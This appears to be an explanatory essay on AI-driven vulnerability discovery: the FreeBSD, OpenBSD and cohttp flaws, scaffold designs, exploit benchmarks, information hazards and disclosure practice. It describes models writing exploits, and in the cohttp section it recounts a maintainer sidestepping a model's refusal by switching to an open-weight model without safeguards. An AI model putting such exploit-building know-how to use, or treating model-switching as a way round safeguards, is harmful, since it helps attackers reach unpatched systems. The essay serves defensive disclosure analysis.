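# Publishing how AI finds software vulnerabilities: who gains from the write-ups, and how developers decide what to reveal

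## What is made public when AI finds a software flaw?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine across a network. Companies and researchers who find vulnerabilities with AI usually report them to the software's maintainers. Many then publish a write-up, a public account of how they found or exploited the flaw. A write-up can also include the instructions the researchers gave the model, the software they built around it, the money they spent and the model's test scores.

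Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a flaw in EDK II. Most hardware makers use this open-source code to build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. Google had published its own analysis of the flaw a week earlier. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's team found it in May with a review system built on its Gemini models, and Anthropic found it independently in early September with an unreleased model. Both accounts are useful to administrators who must protect servers and to people who want to break into them.

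### One flaw, from private report to public write-up

FreeBSD is an open-source operating system that many organisations run on their servers. In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a serious flaw in it. The flaw, which dated from 2008, was in code that checks the signatures on messages arriving at a file server. FreeBSD (2026) explained in its security advisory that the code copied part of each message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the space was large enough. An attacker could run their own code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, by sending a message that overran this space.

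The FreeBSD flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, until Anthropic reported it privately to FreeBSD on 19 March. FreeBSD acknowledged the report the same day, according to the timeline in *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's record of the finding. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. The deadline protects users if the maintainer never fixes the flaw. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus a further 45.

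FreeBSD took a week to publish a fix. OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) records that FreeBSD reserved the number CVE-2026-4747 on 24 March. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each flaw one identifier so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. On the same day, a FreeBSD developer wrote the patch, which adds a single length check. FreeBSD corrected all its supported versions early on 26 March (UTC) and issued the advisory about three hours later. The advisory names the affected versions, explains how to install the fix and credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", but says nothing else about how the flaw was found.

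The flaw was now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still open on systems that have not installed the patch. The patch closes the hole on machines whose owners install it, but it also shows attackers where the hole was. In the public note to the FreeBSD patch, *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026) stated in a few lines what the code had got wrong and what an attacker could gain from it. The note was clearer than the advisory about whether an attacker had to log in first. According to markj, no login was necessary. The advisory says the same in one paragraph but refers to an "authenticated user" in the next.

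At this point an attacker still lacks an exploit, a program or sequence of inputs that uses the vulnerability to carry out an attack. The security firm Calif reports in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) that its researchers asked Claude for one on the morning of 29 March and had a working exploit that afternoon. It took about eight hours, of which Claude worked for about four. The advisory had come out on 26 March, three days earlier, and an attacker who started that day could have had an exploit even sooner.

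The method became public later still. On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) revealed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the flaw had been found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced that day and gave only to selected partners. They reported that the model had found and exploited the flaw with no human help after the first request, whereas an outside company had to guide an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, to an exploit. Anthropic released its full technical report on the flaw on 2 June, more than two months after the patch.

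### The parts of a discovery method

Mythos Preview is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. A prompt is the instruction that a user gives it. Because a model only outputs text, it needs other software to search an operating system effectively. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools, divides its work and checks its results. It supplies the source files, runs the programs the model selects for testing and returns the output. A model that works this way, choosing each step based on the last, is called an agent.

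A discovery method consists of the prompts, scaffold, choice of targets and checking steps used to find vulnerabilities with a model. Some methods are much more elaborate than others. For FreeBSD, Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold and a prompt of about a paragraph. Before an engineer reviews any candidate findings, Google's system for firmware cross-checks them, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

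### The layers of a publication

"Publishing the details" can therefore mean different things. The FreeBSD advisory described the flaw but not the method. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) covers three further attacks that give a remote attacker full control of FreeBSD, and it includes the flaws, the working exploits and the exact prompts that Calif's researchers typed. Calif says it included the prompts so that readers can judge how much of the work was human steering and how much was the model. This is a good reason, because a claim that an AI found something "autonomously" is hard to assess without the prompts.

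A run log reveals more than the prompts because it records what the model read, tried and discarded. A write-up can also disclose costs. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, another operating system, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Defenders and attackers should therefore budget for the larger figure.

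Capability scores measure what a model can do across many tasks. In one Anthropic test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Scores may also be published separately from any particular flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) is a post devoted entirely to them.

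| Layer | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker | Does an installed patch make it harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Shows which machines need the fix, and how urgently | Shows where unpatched machines are weak | Yes on that machine, though other code may contain the same mistake |
| Working exploit | Proves the flaw is serious; allows a test of other defences | Gives a ready attack on unpatched machines | Mostly; some techniques carry over to other flaws |
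| Prompts | Wording to try on one's own code | Wording to try on other people's code | No |
| Scaffold design | A plan for a code review system | A plan for a system that looks for targets | No |
| Scaffold code | A review tool without the work of building it | A search tool without the work of building it | No |
| Run logs | Evidence of where the model erred and how much people helped | The same lessons, with details of any flaws found | Only as regards the flaws in them |
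| Costs | A budget for an audit | An estimate of whether a target is worth the money | No |
| Capability scores | Warning of what attacks to expect | Guidance on which model to use | No |

### Why a patch does not settle the matter

Most of the debate depends on the distinction in the last column of the table. Details of a flaw lose most of their danger once the fix is installed, but a method for finding flaws is just as useful after one flaw is patched, because it can be applied to software that nobody has examined yet.

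Carlini and colleagues were much more guarded about the flaws they had found than about the scaffold that found them, even within a single post. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and they judged that it would be irresponsible to give details of those. Instead they printed cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints with which Anthropic can later prove what it held. To show a sophisticated exploit step by step, they chose flaws in the Linux kernel whose patches were more than a year old, reasoning that this added no risk. Yet they described the scaffold without waiting for patches. There is a case for this, since the scaffold was simple and outsiders did not have the model. But they could not have used the age of a patch, their test for publishing an exploit, to decide whether to publish the scaffold, because the flaws it had found were mostly still unpatched.

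Coordinated disclosure has the same limitation. It works because there is a maintainer to tell, a fix to wait for and a date when the waiting ends, but a method for finding flaws has no maintainer. The closest equivalent to a patch would be for defenders to run the method on all the important software first and repair what it finds, and nobody could issue an advisory saying that this work was finished.

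The distinction is less clear in practice, partly because a fix may not be installed until long after it is published. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published its advisory on 22 October 2026, but each hardware vendor must build the fix into its own firmware, and Anthropic expects that it could take months to reach deployed machines. Meanwhile, attackers can work from the patch. To test how well a model can exploit publicly known flaws, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts on them.

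Details of a flaw can also teach something general. The FreeBSD mistake existed in both the kernel and a separate library for ordinary programs, and anyone who understood one copy knew what to look for in the other. Methods, meanwhile, go out of date, since a prompt that made up for an old model's weaknesses may do little for a new one. Calif did its work for *The Taking of FreeBSD* with Opus 4.6 in March, and by the time it published the account, it was describing that model as four generations old and the account as a snapshot.

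How much a published method matters depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the publication than with what they had or could have built without it. Uplift may be small where the models are already good enough on their own. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, in six hours. A plugin is much easier to attack than an operating system kernel, so published methods may still help with harder targets. But the case shows that uplift should now be measured against what a novice can do with AI models, not with a search engine.

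### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), written well before AI systems could find software vulnerabilities, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but expressly leaves open how their harms compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a write-up an information hazard doesn't by itself mean it should have been withheld. Four of the types Bostrom lists apply to finding software flaws.

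A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In bug finding, the equivalent is the exact detail of an unpatched flaw, or a working exploit for it. In the autumn of 2026, two security firms, Calif and Wiz, independently found critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers and security companies prepared protections before disclosure. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that details still leaked online, and that attempted exploits surged as researchers raced to patch. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for such cases. Under this plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz,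 2026). Unlike a pathogen's sequence, which stays dangerous for as long as people are susceptible to it, the details of a software flaw become less dangerous as machines receive the fix.

An idea hazard needs no such detail, because a general idea may be enough for someone able to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. Carlini and colleagues withheld all technical details of their browser exploits but announced that Mythos Preview had found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. A capable reader learns from this that the search is worth paying for. AI agents may make vague hints more useful than they used to be. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose own agents found an exploit when he knew only roughly what it was about.

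An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing to information that is already public. Attackers have many places to look, so a list of promising ones saves them work. The EDK II flaw was in a networking package that had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked that package first among its unmaintained code. The ranking could help both volunteers looking for neglected code to adopt and attackers looking for neglected code to exploit.

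Bostrom's template hazard fits least closely but is perhaps the most relevant. The term covers risks from examples that others can imitate, and Bostrom introduces it with the processes and organisational structures that give one firm an advantage and that a competitor might copy. A published method for finding flaws is a process of this sort. An imitator can learn from it which files to examine first, how to divide them among agents, and when to distrust a finding. The prompts and the scaffold's code are also data in the ordinary sense, so a single write-up may carry several hazards. Removing every detail of every unpatched flaw deals with the data hazard those details pose, but others can still copy the method.

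## What do published bug-finding methods contain, and how much do they add to the model?

Anthropic used a simple scaffold on FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues start a container, a sealed environment without internet access, and put the target program and its source code inside. They run Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, in the container with Mythos Preview as its model, and ask it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test each guess. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with an input that triggers the flaw.

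To cover a whole project, Carlini and colleagues first have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks who a user is gets a 5. They then run many agents in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files, and give each agent a different file so that they do not all report the same flaw. Finally, another agent using the same model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

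The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20 each on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000. The FFmpeg runs revealed several vulnerabilities, including one that human review and fuzzing had missed for 16 years. Fuzzing means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes.

This scaffold contains very little security expertise. Much of its value probably comes from letting the agent check its own guesses. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls a tool that does this a task verifier, and reports that Claude works best when it has one. The verifier is very good for memory errors, because standard software can detect when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. By early March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues had scanned nearly 6,000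 Firefox files with Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, every report described a real bug, but Ben Asher and colleagues count only 22 vulnerabilities among them. The tool can therefore confirm that a program misbehaves, but not whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

Logic flaws are harder still, because a memory checker detects no error when a login page lets the wrong person in. Anthropic therefore pays security contractors to review reports before they go to maintainers. In 89% of the first 198 reviews, the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model.

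### Earlier and more structured methods

Anthropic's design has public predecessors. In 2024 Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, published Naptime, which gave a model a code browser, a debugger and a place to run programs. The project, later renamed Big Sleep, found a memory flaw in the database SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed, according to *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which systems had to find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. They found most of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real ones. The finalists released their systems as open source.

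In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used an even simpler method than Anthropic's. He sent source code from the Linux kernel's file-sharing server to OpenAI's o3 model, with no tools or agent scaffold, and the model found a zero-day. But Heelan chose which code to send himself, which is the job of the ranking step in Anthropic's scaffold.

*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), published in September by the French security firm Quarkslab, describes a far more elaborate workflow. The software first builds a searchable graph of how the parts of the target program connect, then cuts it into slices that an agent can examine. Agents analyse the slices, sort the candidate flaws and write inputs that demonstrate them, then combine flaws into a chain and build an exploit. A human researcher checks every important step. Quarkslab tried the workflow on FreeRDP, a program for controlling another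 computer remotely, and found two vulnerabilities that together let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

Lair keeps a person in the loop because the researcher's attention is the scarce resource. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, closed their reward programme after the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5%. Many of the bad reports were plausible and took hours to dismiss. A workflow that produces more candidate bugs therefore helps only if it also filters out most of them.

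Lair opens with the strong claim that "the edge isn't the AI model" but the system around it. The FreeRDP result is impressive, but it cannot establish this by itself, because a capable model, a structured workflow and an expert all contributed, and a single success does not show how much each one mattered.

Anyone can now download a structured workflow for finding bugs. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a free tool from the Dutch firm Hadrian, a workspace of plain files that any common coding agent can run. In May the training company PentesterLab (2026) listed an eight-stage discovery agent that a third party had based on Cloudflare's work in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In July PentesterLab listed VulnHunter, a loop for Claude Code that the bank Capital One built from its own code review method.

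These methods differ mostly in how they choose where to look and how they check what they find. They all leave the step in between, reading code and noticing a mistake, to the model. Measuring how much the other steps add requires comparisons that change only the model or only the scaffold.

### Changing the model and keeping the scaffold

The best-known comparison of this kind is Anthropic's Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 wrote two working exploits and Mythos Preview wrote 181. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had already found in Firefox and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Its attempts cost about $4,000. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, another 29 attempts came close. Anthropic has not given the exact number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate success rates, but the gap is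 too large for that to matter much.

Both models attacked a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The comparison between the models is still valid because both had the same advantage. However, to work on an ordinary user's browser, the 181 attacks would also have needed a way out of the sandbox.

Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a large public fuzzing programme. They made one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, tier 3 once and tier 5 never. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier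 5. Its total for the first two tiers was two to four times that of either older model, depending on whether the older models' counts for those tiers overlap.

The same pattern appears in ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched vulnerabilities that a model must write exploits for. Cheng and colleagues report that, with the same scaffold and two-hour limit, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. Several of the software's defences were switched off.

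These results are good evidence that a better model helps enormously with writing exploits, but weaker evidence that it helps with finding flaws. In the Firefox and ExploitGym tests, the model received the flaw at the start. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the gap between models was smallest when the task was only to cause a crash.

### The 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the model and the scaffold separately. It gave each model the vulnerable code and the patch for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs embedded in web pages. The model had 300 turns to progress through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Unlike the Firefox test, this one left V8's internal sandbox on, but success still means control of something like one browser tab, not the whole computer.

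Each model ran in a deliberately bare scaffold. In a second condition, the software also guided the model, for instance by telling it to continue when it stopped early. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only, Lee and Brumley added a third condition that replaced the bare scaffold with Codex, the company's own coding agent.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded in running its own code on 21 of 41 flaws across the bare and coached conditions combined. In the bare scaffold alone, it succeeded on 18 and every other model on none. GPT-5.5 was the only other model to succeed at all, on 2 of 41, and it needed a proprietary scaffold to do so. Lee and Brumley's paper, dated a week before Cheng and colleagues' post, reports only one success for GPT-5.5.

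Codex helped GPT-5.5 achieve that success by getting it through the final step. In the bare scaffold, GPT-5.5 had no successes, but it had already completed every other step on the same flaw. Lee and Brumley call the gain "real but small", and it is tiny next to the gap between the two models.

Codex made a bigger difference to partial successes and to cost. With it, GPT-5.5 gained some controlled access to V8's memory on 20 flaws instead of 13, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. That saving matters to anyone who has to search many targets, even if the hardest ones stay out of reach.

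Coaching took GPT-5.5 from 13 flaws to 22 on the same measure, but took Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 down to 8. Failures in the connection to Gemini, which ended runs early, also roughly tripled. Someone who uses a published scaffold with a different model may therefore do worse than with no scaffold.

ExploitBench provides little evidence about discovery, though, because the agent starts with the flaw and its patch. It doesn't have to rank files or filter out false reports, which are the steps most published discovery methods focus on.

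### Reproducing the findings with weaker models

The main evidence that the scaffold matters comes from attempts to repeat Mythos Preview's discoveries with models that anyone can use. In April 2026, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where its data came from and asked them to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments developers charge by. The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how very large numbers wrap round, was much harder. One model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, but another rated the code safe.

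Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which runs its own system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He concluded that the advantage lies in the system, not the model. But most of the searching is done once someone has picked out the right function. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the tests to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Fort had already acknowledged that they were narrower than a search of a whole codebase.

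A more damaging problem emerged when a reader gave one of the models the patched function and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and the patched version in 12 of 18. A model that flags safe code this often has not shown that it can find vulnerabilities. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so a false alarm on 1% of them would leave the real flaw hidden among about 350 false reports.

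In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to meet the first objection with nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner that searches a whole codebase. A cheap model writes a short briefing on every file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds. The scanner uses no ranking and no agent, and it never runs the code it examines. Fort thought a weak model that looks everywhere might match a strong one that has to choose where to look.

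The scanner went through the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. The total cost was under $100, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests on known flaws. Hundreds of findings remained after the review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix, and the security team began to investigate another, a memory error about 26 years old.

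This is much better evidence, because the scanner found those bugs without being given their locations. It still does not show that a cheap model and a simple scaffold are enough, because the last round of sorting also used human judgement and other AI tools. The result for the famous FreeBSD flaw is weaker evidence, because Fort tested only the file known to contain it.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent researcher, clearbluejar, widened the search to the roughly 50 files around that one, using two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Both missed the flaw at first. On repeated attempts, one model's scan of the file found it 17 times out of 17, and the other's review kept it in 11 of 14. A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, is evidently a poor guide to what a model can find. The lasting problem was false positives. One model's full run ended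 with 30 supposed vulnerabilities, of which only one was a real defect, and it was not the famous flaw.

In *Finding zero days with any model*, Niels Provos examines the OpenBSD flaw, which was in code Provos had added to OpenBSD in 1998. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, republished the article from Provos's blog. In Provos's open-source workflow, a coordinating agent keeps a journal of what the other agents have tried and uses it to decide what to try next, without ever reading the target's code. With Sonnet 4.6, the workflow identified the flaw but could not demonstrate it. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand to a working demonstration.

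Provos reports that the improved workflow found new vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four widely used projects, at $30 to $150 per codebase. In one case, Provos changed only the model, to the open-weight GLM 5.1, and the workflow still found an 18-year-old flaw. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models. A smaller model could not run the workflow. Provos infers that the workflow requires a minimum model quality, which commodity models now exceed.

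In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE's full commercial system and Anthropic each found three public FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle, by AISLE's own count. These were new discoveries, so hindsight cannot explain them. But the count leaves out how much money, computing and expert labour each side used. Budgets for this kind of work do differ. The security firm Praetorian, for example, did its own FreeBSD kernel research on one subscription of about $100 a month because it was unwilling to spend $20,000 to $30,000 on tokens.

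None of these efforts reproduced Mythos Preview's exploits, and Fort says the first tests do not show open models finding and weaponising the FreeBSD flaw on their own. So the two bodies of evidence conflict less than the slogans suggest. The model matters most when the task is to build a difficult exploit, while cheaper models with good filtering can already find many of the flaws. There is also a commercial reason for the slogans, since Anthropic sells models, whereas AISLE and Quarkslab sell expertise and systems that can run on other companies' models.

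### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Fort's two tests happen to allow a comparison of the same 3.6-billion-parameter model with and without nano-analyzer. Given the patched FreeBSD function in a single call, the model wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs. Given the whole patched file inside nano-analyzer, it was right all three times, but it also missed the real flaw in one of three runs, which it had not done in the single-call test. The sceptical review seems to have reduced false alarms but caused an occasional miss, although the model was also given different code.

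Clearbluejar's last experiment is a cleaner test because it adds only one stage, in which the same model must trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate check, the stage kept the famous flaw in all five tries. The main weakness is that clearbluejar designed the stage after reading the 30 findings and then tested it on them, so it may do less well on new code.

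*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison on a task related to bug finding. An agent receives a program's source code and a point deep inside it, and must produce an input that makes the program reach that point. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the 60 tasks in Claude Code but only 10.0% in Terminus 2, another general-purpose scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max passed 30.0% in Claude Code, 13.3% in its own developer's scaffold and none in Terminus 2. Within Claude Code, the seven models ranged from 23.3% to 55.0%, so on this task the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one try per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

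Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback alone. When the agents could ask how close an input had come, their average pass rate rose from 19.3% to 36.4%. This supports what Ben Asher and colleagues say about task verifiers. A real bug hunter might gain less, because the feedback tool relied on a route that earlier fuzzing had discovered.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's study addresses the question of published methods most directly. They used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs that picks out suspicious files, sends an agent to investigate them and then has the agent recheck its findings. They scanned a real product whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They tested four models, keeping DeepSec's first and last steps fixed. For the middle step, they gave the agent a short, naive prompt, DeepSec's own detailed prompt, or the detailed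 prompt plus a map of how the code connects. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde stress the difference between the first and last columns. Weighted by severity, the gain is 86% for Gemma, the weakest model, and 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest. They conclude that context helps weaker models most and may be redundant for the strongest.

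The middle column complicates this, because for three of the four models the detailed prompt worked better without the map. GLM-5.1 gained the most, more than doubling its findings, but its cost per run rose about fivefold, from $13 to $71, and the share of its reports that did not hold up rose from 13% to 28%. Some of the gain may come from the model doing more work. Each condition had only two runs, and a model's results with the short prompt could differ by a third from one run to the next.

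Still, the broad result is plausible. GPT-5.5 found 80 vulnerabilities with a naive prompt, so DeepSec's published prompt had little left to add. The two open-weight models gained far more in proportion. If that holds elsewhere, published methods help people with weaker, cheaper models most. These include both volunteer maintainers with no budget and attackers who choose open-weight models to avoid a developer's safeguards.

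However, even the short prompt ran inside DeepSec's scaffold, with its file selection and rechecking. The experiment therefore measures what a better prompt adds to a scaffold, not what the scaffold adds to a bare model. The model also mattered a great deal. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software through the same pipeline, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run ranged from 11.5 to 121. No combination found more than about 60% of the total, so adding a second model may help more than improving the prompt.

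### From scaffold effects to uplift

Publishing a scaffold that doubles what a model finds would not necessarily double what readers find, because many of them could have built something similar without it. Fort says Anthropic's scaffold closely resembled what AISLE and others already had, so AISLE presumably learned little from the description. A novice may have more to learn from it, but can also ask the model how to build a scaffold.

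Otto, the reporter who found a WordPress flaw in six hours, asked Gemini Flash 3.8, one of the two free models, where a beginner might succeed. It suggested WordPress plugins that manage files. Otto picked one, and the model explained which part of the code to search for and what the unfamiliar terms meant. The flaw would let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes, and outside reviewers validated it within 24 hours. Otto's conversation with the model provided two of the things a published discovery method supplies, help choosing a target and guidance on where to look in it.

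Otto's test is a single success on a fairly easy target. It doesn't show how many beginners would try the same thing and fail, or whether Otto would have been faster with a published scaffold. Fort's and Provos's reproductions show that a method together with a public model can find certain flaws. But neither of them ran the same model on the same code, with the same budget, without the method, so their results don't show how much the method added.

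An experiment on uplift would compare people as well as programs. Researchers would recruit novices and professionals and randomly assign them to three groups with the same model, hours and spending limit. The first group would have only the model, but could ask it to design a scaffold, as real users can. The second would also get the published write-up, and the third would get the write-up and its code. The software they searched would need to be private or newly written, so that the model could not recall its flaws from training.

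Reviewers who did not know which group had sent a report would judge whether it was correct, and count the false reports and the hours spent on them. The researchers would repeat the trial with a frontier model and with an open-weight one, because Galea Curmi and Wilde's results suggest that the answers would differ. They would also need to test exploit writing separately from discovery. The uplift from publication would be the difference between the first group and the other two.

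## How little information does an AI agent need to rediscover a flaw?

Most of the cost of finding a vulnerability comes from searching code that turns out to have none. On OpenBSD, the run that found the worst flaw accounted for a tiny part of what Anthropic spent, and a hint brings the next person's cost much closer to that of the one run. If a write-up names the program, an agent can ignore all the others. If it also names the component or the kind of error, the agent may have only a few files to read. Even knowing only that a flaw exists helps, because it gives someone whose first search fails a reason to try again.

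Removing the technical details from a write-up may therefore not protect an unpatched flaw. A person would need those details to repeat the attack by hand, but an agent can sometimes work them out once it knows where to look.

### The flaw in an OCaml web library

Anil Madhavapeddy is a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for OCaml, a programming language. In August 2026 he had to fix a flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and answer web requests. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a visitor fetch files outside the folder that a web server should publish. The library removed any steps in a request that led out of the folder, but it did this before decoding the request, so encoded steps got through.

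The official advisory, OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), dates the private report to 11 August. Madhavapeddy writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that the finder had used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Before studying the flaw in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look through the affected code for problems with file paths. Fable refused because its safeguards block such work and he had no access to Project Glasswing.

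He then turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. It found several related problems. His agent also took less than a minute to write an exploit that worked against a server on his own machine. The refusal delayed a maintainer only until he switched models, and an attacker could have switched just as quickly.

On 14 August Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that other developers could check it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests with encoded path traversals, which the fix was meant to stop. Review usually takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. The corrected version came out on 20 August, so for six days anyone could read the fix but users had no release to install. Posting it publicly did have a benefit, since *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits three reviewers.

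### What the ten minutes prove

Madhavapeddy infers that automated watchers monitor public code repositories. This is plausible, and ten minutes is too short for much human work. But automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites, including encoded path traversal. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-32847* describes the same kind of flaw in an unrelated program, DeepCode, and Julia's *JLSEC-2026-612* describes a closely related flaw in the Julia language's web library. A scanner looking for such flaws could have sent similar requests to Madhavapeddy's site even if nobody had seen the fix.

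We don't know how many such requests the site received in the days before. If there had been none for weeks, coincidence would be hard to believe. Even then, the timing would not identify the watchers. They could have been criminals or a security company, and they could have used an AI agent or an ordinary script.

The probes also came after he had published the fix, so at most they show how fast someone can act on a patch. The evidence about rumours comes from his own experiment with DeepSeek. It is informative, but he gave the agent more than a rumour by pointing it at the affected code and telling it what kind of problem to look for. He reports no run without the hint, so the model might have found the flaw anyway.

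An older experiment that he cites did make this comparison. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the public description and one (7%) without it. Current models are far stronger and would find more without help, so the gap may be smaller today. The result still shows that a short description can account for most of an agent's success when the model can exploit flaws but is poor at finding them.

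Real attackers also act on descriptions alone. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in marimo, a programming notebook. The first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the slightest hint can now be enough for an AI agent to rediscover a flaw, and that existing embargo practices appear incompatible with the speed at which this happens. An embargo is the period in coordinated disclosure when everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret. Schneier agreed that a "mere rumor" suffices. Both were commenting on Madhavapeddy's account, so their agreement adds weight to the worry but no new evidence. Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. The project received about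 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer, and about three-quarters of them contained something worth examining. These figures show that many more people are finding flaws, but not that they are using hints to find them.

### From a patch to an exploit

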